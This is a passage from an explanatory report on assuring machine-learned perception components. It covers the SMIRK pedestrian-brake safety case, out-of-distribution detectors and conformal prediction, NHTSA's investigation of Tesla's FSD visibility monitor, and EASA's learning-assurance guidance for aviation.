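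Developers could also hide failures by moving a boundary after seeing the results. If the component fails too often in heavy snow, they might merge that region with light snow, where it does well, to keep the combined failure rate within the limit. Gerber and colleagues guard against this by finding the groups with one dataset and counting the errors with another. Regions chosen by hand need the same protection, or at least a definition fixed before the tests.

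### A looser rate for rare regions, with the same evidence

The allowed failure rate can vary by condition, since failures in a rare condition add little to the overall rate, as in the airport example. A manufacturer might allow 5% on snowy nights and 1% elsewhere. To support the 5% limit at 95% confidence, the component must pass 59 tests without a failure, instead of the 299 needed for 1%.

The manufacturer could save almost as many tests by keeping the 1% limit and lowering the confidence to 50%, which takes 69 tests without a failure. But a component that fails 1% of the time would pass all 69 about half the time, and one that fails 5% of the time would pass them all in about 3% of attempts, so a pass would not be good evidence that the component meets the 1% limit. Loosening the limit instead gives engineers a higher but well-supported figure, which they can multiply by the frequency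 of snowy nights and include in a fault tree.

A looser rate still puts more risk on people who are out on snowy nights. Someone who walks home in the snow every evening gets little benefit from a good average over all conditions. The same failure may also do more harm on snow, because a car takes longer to stop. A shortage of snowy images does not justify a looser rate, and the rarity of snowy nights can justify one only if the manufacturer has weighed both the added risk to these people and the greater harm.

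## A pedestrian emergency brake that rejects unfamiliar inputs: the SMIRK safety case

A group of Swedish companies and researchers published a complete safety case for a learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022). The component recognises pedestrians for SMIRK, an emergency brake that works only in a driving simulator, and the safety argument includes an out-of-distribution detector. The group also released the software and 185 GB of images, so anyone can check its conclusions against the results.

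When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5s searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, the system checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. If it does, and the object passes some plausibility rules (for example, it can't be in mid-air), the car brakes at full force. The operating domain is deliberately limited to a country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

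The detector can only prevent braking, whereas a warning from the stop-sign recogniser made the car more cautious. Borg and colleagues chose this design because the driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but can do nothing if SMIRK brakes hard for no reason, which could also kill someone. But when the detector rejects a pedestrian as unfamiliar, only the driver can brake.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

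The safety case follows AMLAS, a method that the University of York first published as guidance in 2021. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version. An AMLAS argument is a tree. The claim at the top might be that the component meets its safety requirements throughout the operating domain. Developers split that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly, and they record their assumptions as they go. AMLAS has six stages, each with a template for its part of the tree.

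| Stage | What developers have to show | What the SMIRK team did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which safety requirements of the system depend on the component, and in what operating domain | Required braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| 2. Requirements | That the component's own requirements follow from those of the system | Set limits on missed pedestrians, false detections and position errors |
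| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Wrote 20 data requirements and generated three separate datasets |
| 4. Learning | That the model and training method are suitable, and that the model passes the developers' own tests | Trained the network and tested it on internal test data |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets its requirements on data that played no part in its development | Had engineers from another company test it on verification data |
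| 6. Deployment | That the component still works inside the whole system, which can cope with its errors | Ran 38 simulated scenarios and their variants, and kept a log of known errors |

The stages can repeat. If verification shows that the network fails in certain conditions, the developers may have to revise its requirements and collect more data. AMLAS is mainly for models that developers train on labelled data before deployment, and Paterson and colleagues exclude large language models.

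AMLAS specifies which claims need evidence, but developers have to decide how much is enough. Even for one pedestrian on an empty road, the safety case needed 34 items, including requirements, datasets, test logs and arguments.

### Borrowed pass marks and three training figures

Borg and colleagues adapted most of their requirements from an earlier study of pedestrian detection at crossings. The main pass mark, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked that it was feasible and later tested the whole system. Pai derived the airport figure from an aircraft target, but nobody derived this pass mark from an acceptable collision rate, so SMIRK could meet every requirement without anyone knowing how often the brake would fail.

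The data requirements call for pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, at every angle, and at speeds from standing still to 15 km/h. Each label must enclose the whole person in a box at most 10% larger than necessary. Other requirements concern the balance of ages and genders. None of the requirements gives a minimum number of images for any condition.

The team produced the images by running 616 scenarios with each of eight simulated people, then divided the people among the datasets. The training data contained two men and a woman, all in ordinary or business clothes. The developers' internal tests used another man and woman, and the verification data contained a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. The data as a whole met the requirement to include all types of pedestrian, but the training data had no child or road worker. The verification is therefore a demanding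 test of how the component handles people who are missing from its training data.

It is a weaker test of anything else because the verification team, though independent, took its images from the same simulator and scripts as the training images, so the two sets share many of the same gaps. Borg and colleagues also point out that nothing appears in the simulated scenes unless somebody adds it. The only objects that could be mistaken for a pedestrian were five plain shapes: cylinders in the development data, spheres and cones in the internal tests, and cubes and pyramids in the verification data.

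### An autoencoder as the detector

SMIRK's detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. In this case it compresses the image to 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of the original. Training minimises the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the original values xᵢ and the rebuilt values x̂ᵢ:

error = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

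An autoencoder that has learned to compress images of pedestrians should reconstruct other images poorly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar input. A small error doesn't guarantee that the input is familiar, because a smooth, plain object can be easy to reconstruct even if the autoencoder has never seen one.

The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. It could detect nightfall or heavy fog, but not the plain shapes, which made too little difference to the total error. The team had more success when they cropped the image to the box around the supposed pedestrian and stretched the crop to typical human proportions.

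The SMIRK team set the error threshold at 0.004, which rejected about as many validation images as there were images of cylinders. Cylinders made up 0.23% of the development data, or about 64 of the 27,843 validation images. The threshold therefore depends on a single shape and on a proportion the team chose.

The autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from people within 10 metres of the car, so the team turned it off at that range. Borg and colleagues blame a shortage of training images showing people close up. A shortage of training data can therefore make a learned detector unreliable, just as it can the network the detector checks.

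The team also decided that an object rejected once stays rejected, so one false rejection in SMIRK can cancel braking for a person for the rest of the encounter. At the airport, by contrast, a sign needed only 6 detections in 12 images.

### The road worker

The table shows the main results on the verification data. A detection counts as correct if the area shared by the network's box and the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

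| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of all images within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, as a share of all images within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

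The network alone exceeded the limit on false detections, and adding the detector brought it within the limit. The component also easily met the requirements on position (no error above 13 cm, against a limit of 50 cm) and speed. The verification team concluded that it met every requirement.

The last row of the table contradicts this. The written requirement allows the network to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image runs, but the team tested it against a 3% limit. With the detector, the component misses more than once in 2.3% of runs, so it passes the test but fails the written requirement. The network met that requirement without the detector.

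The averages also hide a large difference between the three people in the verification data.

| Group | Images of people | Missed by the network alone | Missed with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Road worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| Partly outside the picture (any of the three) | 1,031 | 165 (16%) | 226 (22%) |

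Most misses of the child occurred more than 80 metres away, outside the range the requirements cover. The results for the road worker are more worrying. The network found him as reliably as it found the woman, but the detector of unfamiliar inputs rejected 2,546 of those correct detections, which made up 92% of all the pedestrians it wrongly rejected.

All these rejections were within 50 metres of the car. Since each person appeared in the same scenarios, the road worker should account for about 29,000 of the images at that range, so SMIRK missed him in 8% to 9% of them. The limit is 7%, so the component passes on average but would fail for road workers alone. The safety case's log of known errors includes distant children and partly hidden pedestrians, but not the missed road worker.

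The scenario tests were unlikely to reveal the problem. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, although it hit two people who started 15 and 20 metres from the car. Only four of the scenarios used the road worker, and a component that wrongly rejected him at the start of 9% of encounters would pass all four about two-thirds of the time.

An input can be unfamiliar and still belong to the operating domain, like the pedestrian in a snowstorm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from York (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), gives the example of a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. An autoencoder's reconstruction error does not separate such inputs from those outside the domain. SMIRK should reject a pyramid and brake for a road worker, but neither appears in its training data.

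The review also recommends giving a detector a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. SMIRK's detector only had to reject false detections that did not resemble the training data. A limit on wrong rejections for each type of pedestrian would have exposed the problem with the road worker.

### Distance, disagreement and conformal prediction

Developers can look for unfamiliar inputs in other ways. One is to measure how far an input lies from the training data, usually by comparing values inside the network or at its output, because similar objects can have very different pixels. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

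distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of values for the new input, μ is the average for training examples of the predicted class, and S describes how those examples vary. Differences count for less in directions where the training examples vary a lot. If the values followed a bell curve, developers could calculate how often a familiar input would exceed a given distance. In real networks they seldom do, so developers have to measure the false-rejection rate. They also have no formula for how many unfamiliar inputs will be far away.

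Another approach is to ask several models and see whether they agree. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, describe two common versions. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network several times, with different units randomly switched off each time. If M models give the probabilities p₁ to p_M, with average p̄, the disagreement is:

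disagreement = (1/M) · Σ (pₘ − p̄)²

Suppose five models put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.6 and the disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.068. If all five said 0.6, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. The spread in the first case suggests epistemic uncertainty, because the training data did not determine what the models should learn. Agreement on 0.6 suggests that the image itself is ambiguous, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

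Models can agree on a wrong answer, since those with the same gap in their training data can make the same mistake. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computing as running one. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles and dropout useful for testing and for systems with low safety demands, but insufficient for most safety-critical uses at runtime.

Conformal prediction does offer a guarantee. It turns any of these scores into a threshold with a known false-rejection rate. Developers calculate the score for n familiar examples that they kept out of training, called the calibration data, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To reject at most a share α of familiar inputs, they set the threshold at the score in position k:

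k = (n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 examples and α at 1%, k is 99, so the detector rejects any input that scores higher than every calibration example. If a new input comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 1% chance of being the highest. Christensen and colleagues set the boundary of their data-derived operating domain in the same way.

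A classifier can use the method to give a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Here the score measures how badly a label fits an image, and the set contains every label whose score is within the threshold. With α at 5%, the set contains the correct label at least 95% of the time. A large set indicates that the classifier's prediction is uncertain.

The guarantee holds on average over all inputs, so it can fail badly in a rare condition. If 2% of images show snow, a classifier whose prediction sets contain the correct label for 96% of other images and 46% of snowy ones still reaches 95% overall. Developers can calibrate separately for snow, but they then need at least 99 snowy examples to limit missed labels to 1%.

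The limit α on the false-rejection rate also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples and α at 1%, there is about a 37% chance that the true rate is above 1% and about a 5% chance that it is above 3%. Larger calibration sets reduce this variation.

Finally, the guarantee requires new inputs to resemble the calibration data closely enough that someone shown all of them in random order could not tell which were new. Successive video frames do not meet this condition, and neither do images from a car's first winter in a new country. The guarantee therefore covers how often the detector wrongly rejects familiar inputs, but not how many unfamiliar inputs it catches.

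### Setting a threshold

Suppose a detector scores unfamiliar images higher than familiar ones 98% of the time, an excellent result on a benchmark. In this invented example, both groups of scores follow bell curves of the same width, with centres 2.93 standard deviations apart, and one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. The table shows what happens to 100,000 images at three thresholds.

| Share of familiar images rejected | Familiar images rejected | Unfamiliar images caught | Unfamiliar images missed |
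|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 90 | 10 |
| 1% | 999 | 73 | 27 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 44 | 56 |

At the 5% threshold, the detector rejects nine out of ten unfamiliar images, but fewer than 2% of the images it rejects are unfamiliar. On a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, about 95% of the rejected images would be unfamiliar.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Moving from 0.1% to 1% catches 29 more unfamiliar images but adds 899 false rejections, or 31 for each extra catch. Moving from 1% to 5% adds 235 for each extra catch. Of the three, 1% is the best choice if missing an unfamiliar image does between 31 and 235 times as much harm as a false rejection. If unfamiliar images were ten times rarer, each extra catch would bring about ten times as many false rejections.

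At ten images a second, 100,000 images amount to less than three hours of driving, and even the 1% threshold would produce an average of six false rejections a minute. That might be tolerable if the car responded only by increasing its distance from the vehicle ahead, but drivers would not put up with six warnings a minute.

In SMIRK, a false rejection means not braking for a person. Within 80 metres, the detector removed 307 false detections from the verification results but added 2,762 misses, about nine for each one removed. About half of the original false detections were children whom the network had found but drawn inaccurate boxes around, so the true ratio was worse. The ratio would be different on a real road, since people appeared in 97% of the verification images. Borg and colleagues could defend this trade-off if ghost braking were dangerous enough, but they would need to know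 how often the car encounters people and how often it encounters objects that look like them, and the simulator cannot provide those frequencies.

### Why no detector can catch everything

Detectors learn mainly from familiar inputs, which limits what they can achieve. Suppose a distant object fills only a few pixels and could be either a child or a kind of post the network has never seen. If both produce the same image, the detector must treat them alike. Whether it should accept or reject that image depends on how often each object produces it, and the detector can't learn how common the posts are from any amount of data about children.

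Fang and colleagues turned this reasoning into a proof in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They showed that without restrictions on the unfamiliar inputs, no learning method can always come close to the best possible detector, however much familiar data it has. A method can succeed under narrower conditions, for example if the number of possible inputs is finite, familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, and the method can choose from a wide enough range of detectors.

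The proof does not make detectors useless, but it supports the decision by Kläs and colleagues to give them no numerical credit.

Two of SMIRK's authors later tested a detector on images of real roads. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) used Mahalanobis distance to reject pixels from three networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The networks had trained on Cityscapes, a set of images mostly from German cities. The paper set an example requirement that, after rejections, the error (one minus the overlap between predicted and true areas) must be at most 15% and at least half of the pixels must remain. The table shows how many pixels each network could keep while meeting the 15% limit.

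| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab with MobileNet | DeepLab with ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other cities in Cityscapes | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Karlsruhe, Germany (KITTI-360) | 86% | 46% | 93% |
| South-east Germany (A2D2) | 0.3% | 0.01% | 43% |
| United States (BDD100K) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Israel (BDD100K) | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

On the American images, a network had to reject more than 99% of the pixels to reduce the error to 15%. For PSPNet, stricter thresholds sometimes increased the error, because the detector rejected correct pixels faster than wrong ones. Even these are best-case results, because Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds on each image, which a moving car could not do.

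Two of the three networks failed badly on the A2D2 images, which are also German, so distance from the training cities cannot fully explain the failures. The datasets differ in their cameras and labelling, and the test cannot separate these effects from differences between the streets. A carmaker that fitted a new camera would face some of the same differences.

More recent research has not solved these problems. Hodge and colleagues conclude in their October 2025 review that detectors still do much worse on unfamiliar inputs that look like familiar ones than on obviously strange ones. They describe one comparison in which no method was best across all datasets and networks. In another study they describe, 20 detection methods performed worse when trained on data with wrong labels, and many could not distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network had misclassified.

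### Linking uncertainty to causes of risk

The detectors described so far react to unfamiliar inputs without determining why they are unfamiliar or whether that matters for safety. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) instead starts from the causes of an accident. Its example is a self-parking car that uses a learned component to detect pedestrians and other obstacles.

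They first list what the car has to be able to do, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions on which each ability depends. They then draw a fault tree for the hazard of hitting a pedestrian. Its branches lead back to conditions the car can measure, including rain, fog, lighting and speed, each with numerical limits. Heavy rain, for example, means at least 0.77 cm an hour.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance next convert the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events with a table giving the probability of each event for every combination of its causes. They add the completeness of the training data, the disagreement from Monte Carlo dropout and the quality of the tests. During a drive, the car feeds the conditions it observes into the network, which calculates how much confidence to place in the detector at that moment.

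Suppose the tables put the probability of detecting a pedestrian at 0.99 in dry weather and 0.90 in heavy rain. If heavy rain is certain, the car's confidence in detection falls to 0.90. If a doubtful sensor reading makes heavy rain only 80% likely, and the alternative is dry weather, the confidence is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.99, or about 0.92. The car could slow down or hand over to the driver when the confidence falls below a chosen value. This requirement would be graded and checked while the car is moving, and engineers could trace each drop in confidence to a named condition.

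The result is only as reliable as the tables, which experts fill in at first and developers can update from simulations. An uncertainty wrapper also responds to named conditions, but its bounds come from counted errors. The measure of data completeness is also weak because it is the share of the dataset that shows relevant scenarios, so ten snowy images in a hundred score the same as 100,000 in a million.

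Operating limits learned from simulations can be wrong. In one example, a decision tree learned the limits of the operating domain from simulated drives. Under two of its rules, a car travelling faster than 57 km/h in very heavy rain is inside the domain when visibility is below about 2.6 km, but outside it when visibility is better. An engineer would notice the mistake in rules this short, but might not find it in a table with hundreds of entries.

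Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the confidence value changed with the weather. They did not report whether low values coincided with missed pedestrians, or whether the method predicted errors better than dropout alone.

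## Tesla's visibility monitor: a runtime requirement tested on the road

SMIRK runs only in a simulator, but Tesla has put a runtime monitor into cars that people drive every day. The monitor is part of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises and stays ready to take over. FSD relies entirely on cameras to perceive the road. Its monitor, the degradation detection system, is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and alert the driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether it does so, and early enough.

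### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four Teslas with FSD switched on had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust and crashed. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), one crash killed a pedestrian and another involved a reported injury. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

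In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. This is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). The opening notice, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes. Its casualty table lists one death, one injury and two "injury incidents", one of which may be the fatal crash. NHTSA lists no owner complaints.

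In the 2024 notice, the suspected defect was a failure of FSD's engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility, such as fog. By the 2026 notice, it had changed to a failure of the monitor to detect degraded camera performance and warn the driver.

Tesla developed the monitor in 2021, when it began to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA also plans to analyse six more recent incidents.

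Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, three out of nine would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 70%. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated monitor, although in March it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

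### What nine crashes can show

NHTSA has not determined that the monitor is defective. Nine crashes cannot show how often it works or fails, because there is usually no crash to report when it warns a driver in time, and an attentive driver may brake even without a warning. Calculating a failure rate would require a count of all the times FSD was used in glare, fog or dust. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but these figures would not show how many of those miles were driven in poor visibility.

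The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA is concerned with what the cameras can see, and does not attribute the crashes to thin training data. If glare hides a stopped car completely, the uncertainty is aleatoric, so FSD would need better sensing rather than more images of glare. NHTSA notes Tesla's April 2025 statement that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates degradation from glare. The agency has asked for material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", whose contents are not public.

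More images of glare could still help the monitor, which only has to recognise that the view is poor. At least part of the monitor seems to be learned. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks about two updates, the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker, and how many of the training, validation and test examples for each show fog, glare or airborne dust. The counts would indicate whether the monitor's own data are thin.

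Tesla had until 12 August to reply, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about alerts and false detections (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no public answer, defect finding or recall over the monitor. A Tesla recall of similar size that August concerned doors (Sinkewicz, *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles over doors*, 2026).

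Much of the evidence may stay secret. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) covers marked parts of its first response, including explanations of what FSD can do in reduced visibility. A later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In a separate case brought by the Washington Post, a federal judge ruled that Tesla's crash narratives and software versions qualify as confidential, but could not conclude that releasing data on the operating domain would cause harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). Outsiders could find the missed road worker in SMIRK's published results, but they cannot check Tesla's monitor the same way.

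### Five parts of a monitor requirement

NHTSA's July letter sets no pass marks, but its questions cover everything that a requirement on a runtime monitor has to specify.

| Part of the requirement | What NHTSA asks Tesla for |
|---|---|
| Conditions to detect | The conditions that make FSD worse, and which of them the monitor can and cannot recognise |
| Detection probability | Counts of correct and missed detections |
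| False-alarm rate | Counts of false detections, and any trade-offs from attempts to reduce them |
| Warning time | The intervals from the first appearance of an obscurity to its recognition, to the alert and to disengagement |
| Action | What the car does at or before disengagement, what the driver sees and hears, and how quickly drivers react |

"Poor visibility" is too vague a condition to test. NHTSA limits it to situations the car cannot overcome itself, since wipers can deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness. In its letter, NHTSA also asks how far away FSD can detect objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Engineers could use such distances to set a measurable trigger, such as requiring the monitor to raise an alert whenever the cameras' detection range falls below the car's stopping distance.

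Because these conditions have names and are fairly common, developers can measure how many of them the monitor detects, as with the GPS check in the stop-sign example. An out-of-distribution detector might be unsuitable here, because a network trained on many images with glare could classify an image as familiar even when glare has blinded the camera.

Even with a high detection rate, a warning can come too late or the driver can respond incorrectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitor detects 95% of dangerous episodes of glare, 90% of those detections lead to a timely alert, and the driver responds correctly to 80% of the timely alerts. The warning then works in 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%, of episodes. The stop-sign calculation gave credit for every flagged miss, but when the response depends on a driver, the credit should be based on how often the warning works, which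 is 68% in this example.

Changing an alert can alter the last of those percentages without affecting the detector. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver looking away from the screen could easily miss a silent alert. But drivers may learn to ignore a chime that sounds too often, so the change might help if most of the alerts were unnecessary. NHTSA has asked for the studies behind the decision. It also wants to know whether Tesla's efforts to prevent unnecessary braking in poor visibility led the system to miss more real hazards.

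### How early the alert has to come

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels 90 metres before the driver brakes if the driver takes 3 seconds to understand an alert and respond. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes another 30² / (2 × 6), or 75 metres. To stop before hitting a stationary obstacle, the driver therefore needs the alert at least 165 metres away, a distance the car covers in 5.5 seconds at its original speed. The reaction time and braking rate are assumptions, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for its own research on reaction times.

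| Time to the obstacle when the alert sounds | Distance to the obstacle | Distance left for braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 30 m | None | 30 m/s |
| 3 seconds | 90 m | None | 30 m/s |
| 4 seconds | 120 m | 30 m | about 23 m/s |
| 5 seconds | 150 m | 60 m | about 13 m/s |
| 5.5 seconds | 165 m | 75 m | No impact |

A test that ignored timing would count an alert one second before impact as a correct detection, even though it would come too late to reduce the speed of the crash. A requirement therefore has to count late alerts as misses. The deadline for an alert depends on the traffic. If the vehicle ahead is moving at a steady 20 m/s instead of standing still, the driver needs a gap of only about 38 metres when the alert sounds.

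If the monitor also takes 2 seconds to recognise glare, the car travels another 60 metres, for a total of 225 metres from the onset of glare to a standstill. Testers who measured only the time between the alert and the crash would not know whether a late warning came from slow recognition or from a delay in alerting the driver. In its letter, NHTSA asks for these intervals separately.

In fog, an alert triggered by the sight of an obstacle may always come too late. If neither the cameras nor the driver can see beyond 100 metres, a car at 30 m/s cannot stop in time even if the alert comes as soon as a stopped vehicle is visible. The monitor has to respond to the fog itself, and the car has to slow down before any obstacle appears. With the same reaction time and braking rate, the car could stop within 100 metres only at about 21 m/s or less.

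How much warning the driver needs also depends on what the car does while they react. If FSD switched off as the alert sounded, nobody would be controlling the car for 3 seconds. If it instead braked gently at 2 m/s² during those seconds, the car would slow to 24 m/s, and the total stopping distance would fall from 165 to 129 metres. An alert 4.3 seconds before the obstacle would then be early enough. But automatic braking makes false alarms more serious, since a car that slows for no reason on a motorway may surprise the driver behind.

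### The driver as fallback

FSD relies on a supervising driver by design, so a monitor that gives no warning does not cause a crash by itself. Drivers can notice fog or sun glare, and Tesla instructs them to watch the road at all times. This is a reasonable argument for a less demanding requirement on the monitor, but only if drivers stay attentive when it gives no warning.

Suppose the monitor misses 10% of dangerous episodes and the driver overlooks 5% of them. If the two failures are independent, both occur in 0.5% of episodes. But when no alert comes, a driver may assume that the cameras have a clear view. If drivers overlook 30% of the episodes without an alert, both failures occur in 3% of all episodes, six times as many. Low sun can also blind the driver and the cameras at the same time. The airport sign detector's lenient target likewise depended on an attentive crew.

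NHTSA observed in its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) that drivers may not know they are responsible for choosing the operating domain, that is, for deciding whether conditions are suitable for FSD. A driver can hardly make that decision without knowing what the cameras can handle, and Tesla's publicity has made this harder to judge. NHTSA asks Tesla to confirm or correct statements including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Driving into blinding glare is normal use if that post defines the operating domain, but if the domain excludes such glare, the driver has to recognise it and take over, perhaps without any warning.

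An e-mail enclosed with the 2024 letter contains a related complaint that Tesla's social media account was reposting videos of people who had stopped paying attention, even though Tesla had told NHTSA that drivers must remain vigilant. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, objected to another feature because it might encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD and rely on it too much.

Regulators have acted on concerns about driver attention before. An earlier engineering analysis of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, preceded a recall in December 2023. According to an NHTSA document reproduced in autoevolution's *NHTSA opens recall query into Tesla Autopilot safety concerns following software update*, Tesla concluded in its recall filing that Autopilot's controls may in certain circumstances be insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision. Engineers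 who count on the driver in a fault tree therefore need to measure how often drivers take over in time. They should test with the alerts the car gives in use, and with drivers who have already spent hours with a system that seldom needed them to intervene.

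## Aviation: EASA's learning assurance and its rules on data

Aircraft equipment needs approval before anyone flies with it, so an aviation regulator has to decide in advance what evidence to accept. NHTSA, by contrast, began questioning Tesla after cars with the visibility monitor had crashed. For learned components, EASA uses learning assurance, a series of development steps that extends the assurance methods for ordinary software to data and training.

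EASA describes the steps in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, the second issue of which is from March 2024. The paper is not binding, and EASA presents it as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. Until there are formal rules, EASA can apply these objectives to individual projects, for example through special conditions attached to an approval. The UK CAA takes a similar approach in *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, because the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover systems based on machine learning.

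### Proposed rules and a late standard

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They contain general requirements on assurance, human factors and ethics for all areas of aviation. The public comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will write the general requirements into the rules for particular areas. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, but had not published it when Ryan wrote.

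EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to systems that operate with little or no human involvement and to additional techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

Developers will also need an industry standard with more detailed procedures. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing one together, called ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, they expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

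NPA 2025-07 is also EASA's response to the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, lists safety components in transport among the high-risk uses. The Act's high-risk requirements apply to certified aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that new aviation rules must take them into account. One requirement is that training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as complete as possible for their purpose. The Act gives no figure for any of these, so EASA has to turn them into criteria an engineer can check.

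The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Because these requirements reach aviation through EASA's rules, the new dates do not by themselves determine when an aircraft manufacturer must comply.

### From the aircraft to the dataset

EASA defines learning assurance as the planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The component must also reach a stated level of performance and cope with new inputs and disturbances.

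Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why the usual software checks are not enough. Testers of ordinary aviation software check that their tests exercise every part of the code. In a neural network, every input passes through all the units, so a single test image can cover 100% of the program. This coverage doesn't show how the network will handle other images, so developers have to look at coverage of the operating domain instead.

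Engineers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) applied parts of EASA's guidance to a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A network searches images from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing site, and the aircraft must not land if the network finds any. *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2023) first described the work. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) is an extended version with detailed results.

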